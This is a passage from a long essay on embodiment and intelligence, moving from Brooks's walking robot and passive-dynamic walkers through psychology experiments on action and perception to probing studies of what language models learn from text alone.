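Nothing in the network represented a person, a route or a goal. Brooks concluded that a robot doesn't need to combine its sensor information in one central place, because most conflicts between layers can be resolved in the commands to the motors. Control was mostly decentralised, and 48 of the 57 automata formed six identical sets of eight, one for each leg.

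Genghis is good evidence that walking and following don't require a central model, but much weaker evidence about intelligence in general. It followed only what it could currently detect, so its sensors always supplied what it needed for the next step. If a person it was following went behind a cupboard and stayed there, the robot would soon stop, because it kept no record of where anyone had gone. It also learned nothing. Brooks chose every layer himself, although he had compared his method to evolution.

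The experiment also didn't show that the body had to be physical. Brooks used a real robot to make sure he hadn't overlooked a problem that would make the design fail in practice. This was a sensible precaution, but a sufficiently accurate simulation could have served the same purpose.

### Legs that need little control

A motor drove every joint in Genghis's legs. Passive-dynamic walkers, which the engineer Tad McGeer pioneered in the late 1980s, have no motors or controllers. They are jointed legs that walk down a gentle slope, much like toys that inventors were patenting in the 1880s. The free leg swings forward like a pendulum, and gravity replaces the energy lost each time a foot hits the ground. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first such walker with only two legs, knees, and the freedom to move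 in all three dimensions.

A passive walker stops on level ground because gravity no longer powers it. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presented three robots, built at Cornell, Delft and MIT, that used small power sources instead. The Cornell robot had a passive hip, and knees that swung freely and locked themselves when the leg straightened. It used power mainly to push off with its ankles. Its control program had 68 lines of code and received about 20 bits of information per step, of which about seven concerned the outside world.

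Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the weight moved and the distance covered. The Cornell robot's cost was 0.2, about the same as a person's. The estimate for Asimo, a humanoid that Honda controlled in the conventional way, was 3.2, or 16 times as much. (Scientific American reported a smaller gap at the time, of about ten times.)

The comparison overstates the Cornell robot's advantage, because Asimo could turn, stop and climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could only walk forward. Collins and colleagues report that even when best tuned, their robot walked successfully on about 30% of attempts. It fell on uneven ground, and on average one part broke per day of testing. Honda had also designed Asimo's control for stability and smoothness, which required some of the extra energy.

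The other two robots had higher costs of transport than Asimo. The Delft robot's was 5.3, almost entirely because it ran on compressed gas and wasted most of the pressure. The MIT robot's was 10.5, partly because it was light and slow but carried a powerful computer. A well-designed body can save energy, but an inefficient power supply or an onboard computer can easily cancel out the saving.

The Delft robot shows most clearly how a body can do a controller's work. Its ankles were built like the axles of a skateboard. When it leaned to one side, the tilted joint steered it in that direction, which helped to stop the fall, just as steering into a fall helps a cyclist stay upright. A conventional robot would measure the lean and calculate a correction, but the Delft robot's program had about 30 lines and measured only the moment when each foot touched the floor.

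But some of the complexity had moved from the program into the hardware. The Cornell team tried various curves and stiffnesses for the feet, and only one combination worked. Developing the unpowered walkers also took by far the largest part of the three teams' effort. A short program therefore doesn't prove that a robot's design is simple, since a full description of the robot would have to include the exact shape of its feet.

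The MIT robot provides the best evidence that a body can make learning easier. Before any training, it could already walk down a ramp with no corrections from its controller to the ankles, so the learning algorithm only had to find out how to keep it walking on level ground. It did so within minutes, on the physical robot and without simulation, and the resulting gait was more stable than any the engineers had designed by hand. Measuring how much the body contributed would require running the same algorithm on legs that could not already walk down a ramp.

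### What Kirsh thought the robots lacked

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, published in the same journal volume as *Intelligence Without Representation*. Kirsh interprets Brooks as claiming that perhaps 97% of human activity requires no concepts. Kirsh uses "concept" to mean an ability to identify what different things have in common and to think about it in new combinations. Someone with the concept "red" can think of red apples and red paint, and can wonder whether something out of sight is red.

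Kirsh agrees that creatures can do a surprising amount without concepts. His example is a jigsaw puzzle, in which a correct move never spoils a later one, so a player doesn't need to plan ahead. Trying a piece in a gap also shows which details of its shape matter. Similarly, a robot in an office building might recognise every door by two corners in the right relation to each other, without a general theory of doors.

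The method works only if the present scene contains enough information to choose the next action. Kirsh lists several kinds of activity for which it often doesn't, including predicting what other people will do, preparing for dangers still out of range, following a recipe or taking advice, working out how much paper will wrap a parcel, and creative activities such as music and much of conversation. Making tea for guests involves several of these. A robot like Brooks's might pour and stir, but someone has to work out how many cups are needed and how to stack them on a tray so they reach the parlour unbroken.

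Kirsh also doubted that such robots could transfer a skill to a new object. Herbert, a robot in Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans. A robot that finds cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny circle can't use those cues to pick up a coffee cup. Engineers can add another layer for cups, and then another for flyswatters, but the robot won't discover what graspable things have in common.

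Another of his examples is a household robot that can make a midnight snack. The simplest design would open the refrigerator and choose from whatever was inside according to its strongest current need. But people weigh taste, diet and comfort against one another, and may skip an unpleasant breakfast for the promise of a five-course lunch. To do the same, the robot would need some way to represent the future lunch, which isn't in the refrigerator.

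Kirsh points out that whether 97% of life is free of concepts depends on how one counts abilities. If each thing people can do in a human environment is a separate ability, an enormous number of abilities depend on language and norms. Attempts to count minds face the same difficulty.

Brooks thought critics had misread him. A 2020 historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that he had rejected only traditional AI representations and explicit goals, and that robots could contain "representations which are partial models of the world". This narrows his disagreement with Kirsh, who had already observed that messages on the robots' wires varied with things in the environment and so represented them in a weak sense. They still disagreed about whether engineers could build robots that do tasks such as making tea by adding more layers, and nobody has extended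 Genghis to do that task.

The history of robot vacuum cleaners tends to support Kirsh. The early Roomba, sold from 2002 by a company Brooks co-founded, cleaned floors without a map by bumping into things and changing direction. It worked well enough to sell in large numbers. In 2015 the company introduced a Roomba that mapped the home, so it could clean in orderly rows and return to where it had stopped. By then, the computing power for a map was cheap. Avoiding internal models had a much greater benefit when Brooks designed Genghis, because a small robot could then carry only a few kilobytes of memory.

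Kirsh's examples show that many ordinary tasks require more than a body and a set of reflexes, but none of them shows that a robot would be better off without a body.

### Whether the emphasis on bodies was a mistake

Sloman (2009) went further and blamed the enthusiasm for embodiment for slowing AI down. *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* starts from what he calls a tautology, that a robot which perceives and acts in the world must have a body. He rejects other claims that people often combine with it, including that intelligence, or at least human intelligence, requires a particular type of body, that all cognition is about sensing and moving, and that it all takes place in systems closely coupled to sensors and limbs. He wanted researchers to investigate problems they had neglected partly because physical robots made those problems too difficult to study.

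The complaint about false premises is convincing. Genghis and the Cornell walker are examples of close coupling between sensing, movement and the ground, but two examples can't support a claim about all cognition. It is harder to show that embodiment held up progress, because nobody knows what the same researchers would otherwise have achieved. The large advances in speech and face recognition that followed came largely from better algorithms, faster computers and more data, with little contribution from robot bodies. This suggests that AI as a whole could progress without embodiment, but it doesn't show that work on robots delayed that progress.

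Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, holds that a body is not necessary for general intelligence, but makes a system so much easier to teach that trying to do without one would be foolish. His example is the word "in". Cyc, a project whose staff wrote out common-sense knowledge in formal logic, distinguished and defined 14 senses of the word. Goertzel thought these definitions missed its essential meaning, which people learn from thousands of cases of one thing being in another. A system with a body could store such cases, find patterns in them at various levels of abstraction, and compare a new case with the stored ones or with the patterns. It could also practise on physical relations before having to reason about abstract ones.

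But Goertzel saw no reason to restrict a machine to what its body could teach it. He proposed a "post-embodied" mind, which would have one or more bodies but also knowledge that came from none of them. His system, Novamente, was to combine control of a simple body with conversation and databases of facts. If someone told it that Ben had just given Izabela a red ball, it would need to know that Izabela now had the ball. Engineers could supply the general rule in plain English, so the system would not have to watch people hand things to each other. A person with a brain chip connected to the internet would be post-embodied in the same sense.

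Goertzel also considered whether a machine could learn common sense from text on the internet, but he thought it would need common sense to understand the text in the first place. He expected that teaching a system by conversation alone would be possible but painfully slow. Both judgements were reasonable in 2004, but language models later learned a great deal of common sense from text without first being given it in simple English. This weakens his practical argument for bodies, at least for knowledge that people often write down.

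In a 2009 paper, the AI researcher Pei Wang questioned the distinction between robots and computers. He thought a laptop has a body, since its hardware receives input and produces output. For Wang, the important question was whether a system's experience of its environment affects what its concepts mean and how it behaves. He argued that experience could have both effects in his reasoning program, NARS, on an ordinary computer, because the program revised its beliefs and the relations between its concepts as new information arrived.

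Wang's use of the word "body" is too broad to help answer whether intelligence needs one, because it counts every interface as a body. His condition is still useful because it separates learning from having limbs. Genghis had six legs, but its experience left no lasting trace in its control system, so by Wang's standard it did worse than a program on a laptop that learned from what people typed.

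### What the robots were evidence for

Brooks later gave social learning a larger part in his account of intelligence. In a 2011 essay, he wrote that his work of the previous 25 years rested on two ideas from Turing's 1948 report, embodied intelligence and "cultural search", Turing's term for the way people learn from those around them. Brooks thought that robots designed for social interaction had made it practical to study this kind of learning. The idea fits Kirsh's point that language lets people pass on knowledge that none of them could have discovered alone. It also brings Brooks closer to the developmental claim, since a robot with a face and arms can follow a teacher's gaze or copy a movement. But none of these robots developed anything like an adult's intelligence, and even if one had, it would have shown only that having a body is one way to develop such intelligence.

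The robots gave even less support to the constitutive claim. No number of successful robots could show that a bodiless system must fail, and these robots were good at walking and following, which few people would count as clear cases of understanding.

The practical claim had more support, but only for movement and perception. A suitable body reduced the computation needed for walking, and in the MIT robot it probably reduced the learning needed too. These results come from comparing one body with another, as with the Cornell walker and Asimo, or one control system with another. None of the experiments compared a machine with a body to one without a body on a task both could attempt, such as planning a meal or understanding a story, so they did not show whether a body makes that kind of intelligence easier to achieve.

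## 1991 to 2026: experiments on bodies and thought in people and animals

Psychologists could look for the body's influence on kinds of intelligence that people have and the robots lacked, such as planning meals and understanding stories. They couldn't compare people with and without bodies, but they could disturb the usual link between moving and seeing, check whether language activates the parts of the brain that control movement, and study people whose limbs or senses had been different since birth.

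Much of this work belongs to the embodied cognition programme. One of its founding texts is *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They argued that a creature perceives by moving and by mastering how its sensations change as it moves, rather than by forming an internal picture of the world to consult before it acts. This view is known as enactivism. A person finds out that a sponge is soft by squeezing it, and enactivists think seeing is more like this than it appears.

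In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and later books, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the related argument that people use metaphor to build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. For instance, English speakers say that prices rise and fall, perhaps because they learned as children that a pile gets taller when someone adds to it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) counts such metaphors as part of the evidence that many abstract concepts rest on models derived from the body. The metaphors are common, but a person can say that prices rose without thinking of anything going up, so the words alone don't show how people understand them.

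Psychologists therefore tested a more specific idea, that people understand an action or a scene partly by simulating it with the same brain systems they would use to perform or perceive it. *Routes to embodiment*, a review of the possible mechanisms, predicts that simulating an action should make a matching real action easier and a conflicting one harder. When people see a cup with its handle on the right, for example, they are quicker to press a key on the right. The idea also suggests that people who have never been able to perform an action should be worse at recognising it, and that people who have never seen should know less about how things look. Many enactivists in the programme dislike the notion of inner simulations, so evidence against simulation may not weaken their view.

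### Two kittens in a carousel

The programme adopted an animal experiment from 1963 by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They reared kittens in the dark, then put ten pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanism linked to its harness carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but the ones that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

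Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop visually guided behaviour. Varela, Thompson and Rosch went further and took the result as support for the enactive view that animals see objects "by the visual guidance of action".

Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe several follow-up experiments that make the original more convincing. In one, each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It later avoided the cliff when it looked through the walking eye but not when it looked through the other, which makes it unlikely that riding had simply left the kittens too timid to move properly. In another experiment, kittens that had only ridden got a chance to walk. They learned to stretch out a leg towards an approaching surface but needed more hours of practice than kittens that had always walked, so riding seems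 to have delayed this skill rather than prevented it.

Held found something similar in adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. Deciding where to go was therefore not enough, and they apparently had to practise walking to correct how they walked.

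Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Some found that people adapted just as well when somebody else moved them, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. By the 1970s, according to Bermejo and colleagues, most researchers in the field thought that moving oneself helps adaptation but isn't essential.

The kitten experiment was particularly hard to reproduce. In 1988 Richard Walk and two colleagues asked whether the passive kittens had been paying less attention. They let some kittens sit in a stationary cart and watch toy cars race round a track. Others sat in a go-cart that moved whenever they raised their heads and closed a switch. Both groups could judge depth on the visual cliff, but kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with nothing special to watch or control could not.

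This is awkward for the enactive reading, since a kitten watching toy cars from a parked cart isn't guiding its steps by sight. Bermejo and colleagues point out that the kitten is still active in some ways, because it can move its head and choose what to watch. They think activity comes in degrees and includes shifts of attention, as well as the efforts of an almost completely paralysed patient who learns to control a computer through a brain implant or similar device. That may well be the right way to think about learning. But the broader the notion of activity, the less it has to do with limbs, and a bodiless system might be active in this sense too.

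The visual cliff is also a limited test of what an animal sees, because it relies on the animal walking. *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, a study of a device that replaces sight with touch, raises the possibility that both kittens had the same visual experiences and the passive one just hadn't learned to connect them with its legs. The visual cliff can't distinguish this from a failure to see depth.

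Even on the most generous reading, the experiment only compares two ways of using a body. The kitten in the basket had a body like its partner's, but what it saw did not change reliably with its own steps.

### A pen and a moving hand

In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported an effect that seemed to show that the body is involved in understanding language. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. Some sentences described movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described movement away, such as "You handed Art the pen". People responded faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. Glenberg and Kaschak called this the action-sentence compatibility effect, and proposed that readers simulate the transfer, which prepares the arm to move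 in that direction.

The effect was large. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, it was 155 milliseconds, or nearly 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. In another, it was 170 milliseconds. Many researchers later used the method, and some reported that the effect depended on exactly when people moved.

Eighteen laboratories then tested the effect together, with both Glenberg and Kaschak taking part, and reported the results in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021). In their version of the experiment, people held down a start key while they heard sentences through headphones. If a sentence made sense, they pressed one of two other keys, one nearer to the body and one farther away, depending on whether a square on the screen was grey or black. If it was nonsense, such as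 "Art the pen handed you", they kept holding the start key. The main measure was how soon they lifted their finger from the start key.

The team had published its analysis plan in advance. The team would treat an effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible, and only one above 100 milliseconds as consistent with the earlier literature. After exclusions, it had data from 1,278 people, 903 of them native English speakers.

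When native English speakers heard a sentence about movement towards them, they lifted the finger after an average of 1,928 milliseconds if they had to move the hand towards the body and 1,929 if they had to move it away. For sentences about movement away from them, the averages were 1,941 and 1,942. The direction described in the sentence therefore made no difference to which hand movement was quicker. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. The effect was also close to zero among people who spoke English as a second language, but that result deserves less weight because the team had to exclude a large share of these participants for misjudging some of the sentences.

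Some supporters of embodiment read the data differently. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper from 2023, points out that in almost every laboratory the individual results form two clusters, with some people faster when the directions matched and others slower, so the two groups cancel out in the average. The paper also faults the procedure, which required people to decide on each trial whether to respond at all and then in which direction. The clusters do need an explanation, but a theory that allows a match to speed some people up and slow others down should predict which people will show each effect. Otherwise almost any result would fit it. The procedure also can't explain every failure. Morey and colleagues cite nine earlier experiments by another researcher, eight of which failed, including two that closely followed the original method.

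It is also unclear what the effect would have meant. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that the crucial words, such as "to you" or "to Andy", often came at the end, just before people moved. Their hands might have responded to those words rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

A 2025 study of third-person sentences still describes the effect as essential evidence of embodied cognition, while acknowledging that it is unstable. It is hard to see how the effect can be essential after the 18-laboratory result. Morey and colleagues wrote that their result undermines experiments of this type but has no clear implications for brain imaging or other kinds of tasks.

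### Motor activity in the brain

The best-known imaging result came from Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller in 2004. They scanned 14 people as they silently read verbs for face, arm or leg actions, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Each type of verb activated a different part of the motor system, near or overlapping the part active when the same people moved their tongue, fingers or feet. A natural interpretation is that knowing how to kick is part of knowing what "kick" means.

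Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 2008 that the motor activity could be a consequence of understanding. The reader might first grasp a concept with no motor content, and activity might then spread to the motor system. Something like this seems to happen with pictures. Seeing a picture of an object activates the sound of its name, even in people who don't intend to say it, but hardly anyone thinks the sound is part of recognising the object. Mahon and Caramazza thought the motor activity might still enrich a concept on a particular occasion without being needed for it.

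We can't tell from a scan which of these accounts is right, because it shows that two things happen together but not what would happen if one stopped. Avenanti, Candidi and Urgesi (2013) make this point about watching other people's actions in *Vicarious motor activation during action perception*, and call for studies of brain damage and brain stimulation instead.

It is hard to isolate the motor system in such studies. A magnetic pulse that briefly disrupts the motor cortex can also affect other areas, including visual ones, and brain damage is rarely confined to motor areas. Many patients with movement disorders have difficulty recognising actions, but they often also have problems with attention or spatial perception. A man known as J.R. is a clearer case. Over three years, a degenerative disease damaged much of the network that controls his movements. He had increasing trouble performing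 actions but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

Words for things people see pose a similar puzzle. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, an imaging study, tested blind and sighted people on fine distinctions between spoken words such as "flash" and "sparkle". If sighted people understood "sparkle" by partly re-creating the sight of it, their early visual areas should have responded, but activity there stayed at or below its resting level. Some studies of colour words have found responses in the visual areas of sighted people but not of blind people, and nobody knows why colour words would differ from words like "flash". Neither finding shows that all concepts work the same way.

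### People who have never had arms

A person born without arms has never waved, sawn wood or played the violin. Their motor cortex seems to contain no map of the missing limbs, and the areas that would have controlled the arms serve neighbouring parts of the body. If people recognise an action by covertly imitating it, this person should find arm movements hard to recognise.

*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2015) tested five such people and concluded that they could recognise arm actions normally. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) added three more, compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs, and revised part of this conclusion.

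In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing a guitar. Participants saw each clip in 14 versions, the first lasting a third of a second and each later one longer, and had to name the action as early as they could. The people born without arms were no slower than the others, needing a median of 4.3 versions compared with 4.7.

In the second experiment, participants watched clips of an actor shown only as 12 moving dots, one for each of his main joints and one for his head. Twenty of the clips showed arm actions, and 20 showed actions that people could recognise without seeing the arms. The seven people born without arms who had typical or nearly typical legs recognised a median of 10 arm actions and 18 of the others, while the comparison group's medians were 14 and 17. The eighth, who also had no legs, did worse than the comparison group on both types. All eight recognised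 nearly every one of the same arm actions in ordinary video.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that people normally recognise familiar actions by sight, and that covert imitation helps when sight isn't enough. Imitating an unclear movement might keep it in memory a little longer, the way repeating a telephone number to oneself does, so the viewer has time to work out what it is. This fits the finding that people born without arms are worse than others at remembering a hand posture for even a few seconds.

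The evidence for this helping role is thin. A direct comparison of the two groups on the arm actions shown as dots favoured a deficit by a factor of only 1.6. The eight people born without upper limbs also varied widely. Three had no trace of either arm, but one had normally working hands just below her shoulders and could presumably imitate many finger movements. People born without arms have also never watched their own arms move, so the difficulty with dots might come partly from a lack of visual experience.

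The case of a man known as DC casts doubt on a common test for mental simulation. In the test, people see drawings of hands at various angles and say whether each is a left or a right hand. They take longer when the pictured position would be awkward for their own hand. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a 2021 review, explains that researchers took this delay as a sign that people mentally move their own hand into place. DC was born without arms and has never felt phantom ones, yet he did the task as fast and as accurately as other people, and awkward positions slowed him down too. He must have learned in some other way which positions are awkward, possibly by watching people with hands. Since the delay appears in someone who can't be simulating the movement, it doesn't prove that other people are simulating it.

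DC and the others may have compensated by developing unusually good visual systems, while everyone else relies on imitation. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, a study of people born with paralysed faces, accepts that this is possible. It describes its result as an existence proof, since some of these people read other people's expressions perfectly well. There is also some evidence against compensation. People with missing limbs seem to use the same brain network as others when they recognise actions, and J.R., who was born without trouble performing actions but developed it through a disease, still recognised them normally. But even if people do compensate for a missing limb, they don't need the limb to recognise what others do with theirs.

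### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow and still think "yellow" meant their texture. Colour is a particularly good test because a blind person can learn a cat's shape by touch but has to rely on other people for its colour.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and a colleague at Johns Hopkins University tested what 20 blind and 20 sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. The participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Inverse, a science news site, reported that the two groups did equally well in most cases. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, a study from October 2025, notes that although both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos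 are larger than bears and cows, only the sighted participants thought that bears are larger than cows. It also mentions an earlier experiment in which most blind people could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

These gaps seem consistent with blind people learning what things look like from conversation and general knowledge. People often mention how big elephants are, but have little reason to compare a bear with a cow.

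Bedny's group then asked whether blind people understand how colour works or merely remember which things have which colours. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably share a colour, and that two cars might well not. They also gave similar reasons, saying that a banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, and a car's colour is a matter of taste. Blind people made the same sort of inference about invented objects that nobody had ever described to them.

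Locke thought a blind person could learn the facts but would miss the understanding. Kim and colleagues found instead that blind and sighted people shared the understanding more fully than the facts.

Sighted people tend to judge red as heavier than yellow, for no obvious reason. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age make the same judgement, but less strongly. Blind people can apparently pick up part of the association from language, or from something else they share with sighted people, and seeing colours seems to strengthen it.

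These findings show that a good deal of reasoning about colour doesn't depend on knowing what red looks like, but they don't show that a blind person has that knowledge. Locke's view can still be defended another way, because the blind participants learned about colour from a community in which most people can see. Someone may still need to see colours for others to learn about them without sight.

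### One channel at a time

Together, these results don't show that people could do without the whole body. People can recognise arm movements without having arms, and reason about colour without having sight, but they may still depend on the parts and senses they have left, just as a table with six legs can lose any one of them and stay up because of the other five.

The people in these studies had lost, or never had, particular ways of sensing or acting. DC could see other people's hands, and the blind participants could walk through a market and pick up the fruit. Many people born without arms use their feet to eat, write or handle tools, and when they watch a hand at work, brain areas that control the feet and mouth become active. All the participants had grown up in living bodies that needed food, felt pain and kept their balance. Even the participant who had neither arms nor legs could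 see, eat, speak and turn her head.

The studies therefore count against specific versions of the developmental claim, such as the idea that people can recognise only actions they have performed. They leave open the broader idea that a child needs some kind of body to learn. Nobody can test that idea on people, because every child has a body. Language models lack far more sensory and motor channels than the people in these studies, and researchers have since compared the models' knowledge of words with people's.

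### From people to other minds

If all 18 laboratories had found the action-sentence effect, and every person born without arms had been very bad at recognising a wave, this would have been strong evidence that human beings understand actions with the help of their motor systems. The constitutive claim, however, is about intelligence of any kind, so a defender of embodiment would also have to show that nothing except a body could serve the same function.

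Mitchell sometimes generalises rather quickly from people and animals to machines. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and cultural bias, and uses this to criticise predictions about superintelligent machines. But psychology and neuroscience study people and other animals, so they would contain no examples of such a mind even if one were possible. Her more cautious remark, that it is "not at all clear" whether the attributes of human intelligence can be separated, is easier to accept.

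*What General Intelligence Requires* acknowledges that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available for study. It proposes to keep only those requirements that would apply to any general intelligence, leaving out those that people merely happen to meet. Each requirement also needs support from at least two independent research traditions. This sensibly guards against relying on a single discipline, but it doesn't enlarge the sample. The paper draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and the last three all study human beings. If they agree that concepts come from bodily experience, that may be because they all study the same species.

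## 2020 to 2026: what language models learn without a body

A language model trained only on text has never had any part of a body, so it is a stricter test of the developmental claim than people born without arms or sight. By 2020 such models could write fluent paragraphs about almost anything, and several researchers had described what they thought text alone could not teach.

### What text was not supposed to teach

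Bender and Koller made the strongest prediction in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

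Bender and Koller think the octopus could get through small talk. It might even pass as B when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, by calling it a cool idea, as B used to do when A wrote about ropes and nails. But then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help.

The story illustrates Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), and understanding an expression e means working out the intent i. Intents usually concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A system trained only on text is given the expressions but never the intents, so in their view it can't learn the relation,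 however much text it is given. They compare it to a model trained on all the Java programs on a large website but never shown what any of them does when it runs. Nobody would expect that model to run a program correctly.

They also tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its suggestions about the bear included placing the sticks over one's head. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", it produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum.

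Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, ranked language learners by how much of the world they can experience. The lowest level is a small collection of text, followed by the whole internet, then sights and sounds, then a body (which may be virtual), and finally a social life. They expected a text-only learner to have trouble saying whether a driver chose a compact parking space because the car looked big enough or small enough. A system that had also watched endless video might judge whether a car fits through a tunnel, but it would probably not know whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown anything. A system would need to have handled such objects to appreciate whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

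There was good reason to expect gaps in what language models learn from text, because people leave out of their writing what they assume everyone can see. The most obvious facts may therefore be the hardest to find in text.

Mitchell was more cautious. She compared the neural networks of 2021 to a brain in a vat and thought the main thing they lacked was common sense, including what infants know about space, time, causes and objects. Nobody yet knew how to give machines this knowledge, and she did not claim that only a body could supply it.

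### How the predictions turned out

The prediction about arithmetic had already failed when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model that also learned only by predicting text. After seeing a few examples, it correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test.

Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears and easily answer the questions about parking spaces, frisbees and oranges. These questions are now poor tests, because models can learn from the papers that posed them, which are online. But a reader who makes up a similar question will usually get a good answer too.

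Bender and Koller have a partial defence, because their argument covers only systems that learn from text alone. They accepted from the start that additional data could teach a system some meaning. Most chatbots have since also learned from people's ratings of their answers, and many from images. The defence doesn't apply to GPT-3, which learned only from text.

They could also deny that good answers show understanding. They discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, with no translated examples. They write that if these programs became accurate, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The word can be used this way, but then the octopus could give A excellent advice about the bear without understanding it, and the story would no longer lead to any prediction.

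The story also gives the octopus very little to learn from. A and B never need to tell each other what a stick is, whereas people who write encyclopaedias, survival manuals and children's books explain such things to strangers. Bender and Koller say the quantity of text is irrelevant because no text contains the intents themselves. However, the relations among words might reflect the relations among things closely enough for a good learner to reconstruct much of the world from text.

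### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can look for this kind of reconstruction inside a model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A probe is a second, much simpler model that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. To test for geography, they record the numbers a language model produces for thousands of place names, train a probe to predict latitude and longitude from them, and check its predictions for places left out of the training. If the probe does well, the numbers contained the information. The simplest probes are linear, which means they only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, so they do little computation of their own.

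Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran this test on Meta's Llama 2 models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). A linear probe on the largest model accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, but less than half of the variation for places within New York City. Other probes recovered dates, such as the years historical figures died.

Part of the explanation is that texts tend to mention neighbouring cities together. In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered a rough map of large American cities from word statistics in newspapers, without a modern language model. But this also counts against Bender and Koller's argument, because the position of Chicago is a fact about the world that a system can learn from text without anyone pointing to Chicago.

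Colour is a harder case, since it seems to depend on sight. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, compared the internal distances between colour words in text-trained models with distances in a colour space designed to match how different colours look to people. The two sets of distances corresponded better than chance would explain, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. So a model trained on text can learn some of the structure of colour, much as blind people do from conversation.

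The most thorough experiment concerns the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only lists of moves, never a board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move almost every time. A probe could then read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of about 2%, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

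A probe might find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers to turn over a disc. Its predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it was using something like a board to choose its moves. The successful probe was not linear, which left some doubt about how much the probe itself had computed. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and two colleagues removed most of that doubt by showing that a linear probe also worked if it labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

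Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules. When a network learns about something messier, its internal model can be much less accurate than its predictions suggest. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal, but the street map implied by its directions included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell to 67%, whereas a taxi driver who knew the city would have driven around the closures.

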